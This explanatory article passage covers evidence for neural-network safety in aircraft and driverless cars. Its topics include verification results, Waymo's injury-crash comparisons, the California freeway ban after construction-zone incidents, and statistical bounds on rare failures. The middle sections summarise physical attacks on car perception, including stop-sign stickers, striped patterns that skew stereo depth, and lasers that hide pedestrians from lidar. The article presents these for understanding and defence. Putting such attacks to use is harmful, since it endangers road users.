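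Aerospace companies are already trying out such proofs. Collins Aerospace gave VNN-COMP three networks that use sensor readings to predict how long an aircraft part will last. Verifiers had to check properties such as whether small errors in the readings change the prediction too much, and whether the prediction falls within an expected range for given readings. Seven verifiers settled all 62 questions, proving the property in 45 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 17.

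## Driverless cars and evidence from the road

Engineers can't prove that a driverless car will recognise every pedestrian or closed lane, so the evidence comes from attacks on the cars' components and from the cars' driving records. The attacks show that the components are fragile, yet Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. This is partly because the rest of the car can compensate for a network's mistake before it hurts anyone.

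### What surrounds the networks

In a driverless car, neural networks find vehicles, people and signs in the sensor data and predict where they will move. Other parts of the system can contain a mistake:

- Different sensors measure the same scene in different ways. Cameras record colour and brightness, lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses, and radar uses radio waves.
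- A stored map shows lanes, stop signs and speed limits. If a network misreads a 30 km/h sign as 80 km/h, the car can keep to the limit on the map.
- Planning rules restrict what the car does with the networks' output, for instance by keeping a minimum distance from anything that a sensor detects.
- If sensors disagree or a part fails, the car can slow down and stop. Robotaxis need this fallback because nobody on board is ready to take over.
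- The car can ask a person for help. Waymo says that its remote staff provide extra information in challenging or uncommon situations.

Suppose the camera and the lidar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss a pedestrian only once in a million encounters. But if a tenth of each sensor's misses have a shared cause, such as heavy spray, both miss a pedestrian about once in 10,000 encounters, a hundred times as often.

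The other layers also have limits. A map becomes outdated when a road crew closes a lane, a remote helper can't react in time when a child runs into the road, and stopping in a fast lane can cause a crash.

### Signs, stripes and lasers

An attacker on the road has to change something that the sensors will see from many distances and angles, because they can't edit individual pixels. In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A network trained on US road signs classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in 84.8% of the video frames they filmed from a moving car. They tested only the network, so no map or planning rule could correct the answer. Later attacks don't need stickers. Laskov (2026), in *Fooling and blinding self-driving cars in different ways*, mentions one that uses a flashlight to make a 30 km/h sign look like an 80 km/h sign to the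 system.

Researchers have since moved from signs to distances. A stereo camera takes two pictures from slightly different positions and measures how far each object shifts between them:

distance = (focal length in pixels × spacing between the cameras) / shift in pixels.

*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* used cameras 0.3 metres apart in a 2025 test setup meant to match real self-driving systems. With that spacing and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 10 metres away shifts by 30 pixels between the two pictures. If the back of the car has stripes that repeat every 15 pixels, a shift of 45 or 15 pixels matches the pictures almost as well. A 45-pixel shift would put the car 6.7 metres away, and a 15-pixel shift would put it 20 metres away.

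Repeated visual patterns mislead both traditional algorithms and neural networks, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). In one test, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system estimated that part of the target was close enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, points out that striped fences can cause the same error without any attacker. The team also developed defences that change how the software handles repeated patterns.

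The researchers used simulations and a real vehicle with sensors at a closed test site, not a commercial robotaxi in traffic. Their announcement gives no distances or success rates, so it provides little evidence of how likely such an error is on an ordinary street.

Other studies have mostly tested components. *DepthVanish* (2025) misled two stereo networks and a commercial depth camera with striped patches, after finding that simply repeating a texture worked poorly in the physical world. He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, scratched one lens of a stereo camera, which then measured a surface 21 metres away as about 2 metres away. Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2025), however, tested their camouflage on a full set of perception software in *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale*, and report missed obstacles and faulty path planning.

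Adding another type of sensor makes an attack harder but not impossible. The University of Florida (2022) reported that carefully timed lasers could hide pedestrians from lidar, and heise online's *Study* describes a 2026 attack that makes thermal cameras show obstacles that don't exist. An attacker may have to produce consistent false readings in several sensors at once, and for long enough, to fool a car that compares them.

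*RACF* (2026) measured how an attack's duration affected its success against a small indoor test car. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 50% of the time when it lasted half a second, 90% at one second, and every time at three seconds. The proposed defence uses lidar to check the camera's distance readings.

### Fewer injuries than human drivers

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. By the company's calculation, they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The comparison works as follows:

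1. Count the crashes in which a Waymo car made contact and anyone was hurt, whoever was at fault. Federal rules require the company to report them.
2. Take police records of injury crashes involving ordinary passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways. Count the vehicles involved and divide by the miles that such vehicles drove.
3. Raise this human rate, because police never hear of an estimated 32% of injury crashes.
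4. Give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.

Step 2 counts the vehicles in crashes instead of the crashes themselves because comparing Waymo's rate per vehicle with the human rate per crash would make Waymo look almost twice as bad as it should. For example, if two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100 miles.

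Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. Over the same distance, that is about 183 crashes instead of 1,024. The reduction varies greatly by type of crash.

| Injury crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| With another vehicle at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
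| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of those that remain. The figures don't show how often the Waymo car was the one in front.

Most of the reduction remains without the correction for unreported crashes. The human rate would then be about 2.56, and the reduction would be 74%. Crashes in which an airbag deployed need no such correction in Waymo's method, and they also fell by 82%.

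*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from outside Waymo, reached a similar conclusion. It examined crashes from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police. The researchers had to judge from each crash's description whether people would normally have reported it. The analysis was independent, but the crash reports and mileage came from Waymo.

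### What the comparison can miss

The size of the advantage depends heavily on the human drivers in each city. Waymo calculates a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. Its own rates in the two cities are similar, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles, but the human rates are 6.71 and 2.49. IIHS, which counted all police-reportable crashes, found a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco, and a rate 4% above the human one in Austin, where it had little data.

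The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and old cars. It is the right comparison for predicting what happens when robotaxis replace typical driving, but it doesn't show that Waymo is safer than a careful driver in a new car. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re that partly addresses this problem. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

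Robotaxis often drive empty, so fewer people are on board to be hurt. This probably explains only a small part of the difference, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The count also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, such as when it brakes for an obstacle that isn't there and two vehicles behind it collide with each other. Police data on human drivers have the same gap, but a robotaxi might brake without reason more often than a person does.

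The largest limitation is where the cars drive. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts object that the cars use only urban roads the company has mapped in advance. None of the cities in the data gets much snow. The comparison also excludes freeways, where human drivers have 22% of their police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

### Construction zones on the freeway

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press article *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Around the same time, another Waymo car appeared to try to get past a traffic break, in which highway patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there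 an "imminent hazard to public safety".

The department had acted on this problem before. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) describes restrictions and corrective measures after Waymo cars entered construction zones on 18 May. It links to a June report that Waymo was recalling nearly 4,000 robotaxis to stop them from entering such zones. The measures did not prevent the November incidents. The ban stays in force until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

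Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five operating areas where it had offered them, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* notes that this was the second such halt of the year. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports two recalls in November, one of which still had no fix at the end of the month.

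It is unclear from these accounts which part of the system failed. A closure is hard for several parts at once, because the map still shows an open lane and the usual rules of the road no longer apply. Stopping is also less safe on a freeway than on a city street.

The incidents don't contradict Waymo's safety record, because the record doesn't cover them. It excludes freeways, and Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports that, according to Waymo, nobody was hurt and no car hit anything. A car that drives past road workers without hitting them doesn't add to the crash count, however dangerous that was.

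### How many miles it takes to rule out a rare failure

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, and Waymo says that it hasn't yet driven enough miles to find a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes. Suppose that they happen independently at a rate of λ per mile. The chance of seeing none in n miles is

e^(−λn),

which falls to 5% when λn is about 3. If a fleet has driven n miles without a fatal crash, the 95% upper bound on its rate is therefore about 3/n. To show a rate below one per 100 million miles, which is roughly the US average for deaths, it needs about 300 million miles without a single one.

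Even a very safe fleet can fail this test. If its true rate were one fatal crash per 500 million miles, it would have a 45% chance of at least one fatal crash in 300 million miles. A single fatal crash raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the fleet would then need to drive 474 million miles in total.

Rates of more frequent events can be compared sooner. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, compared with 58 expected from human drivers. With three events, the upper bound on the rate is about 7.8/n, or 2.9 per 100 million miles, far below the human rate of 21. The count may rise because Waymo doesn't classify a case until it has the police report.

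These bounds assume that failures are independent, but the cars in a fleet share their software. If one car mishandles an unusual road closure, every other car that reaches it can do the same, as the three cars on Route 101 suggest. A hundred million miles on familiar streets may therefore include few new situations.

The bounds also assume that the system stays the same, but Waymo's figures combine many software versions. Miles driven before a major change are good evidence only if the change can't have made anything worse. A fleet driving five million miles a week would need 60 weeks to collect 300 million new miles. It could check its injury crash rate within about two weeks, because in ten million miles human drivers would have about 38 injury crashes and Waymo's cars about seven.

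Waymo therefore tests each new version before release, partly in simulation. In one study, it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Such tests are much faster than driving, but they cover only the situations someone has chosen to simulate.

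Engineers could test a repair for construction zones by counting closures instead of miles. If the repaired cars met 3,000 varied closures and entered none, the 95% upper bound on their failure rate would be one per 1,000 closures. Engineers could stage many of these closures on a test track, as long as they were as irregular as the ones road crews set up.
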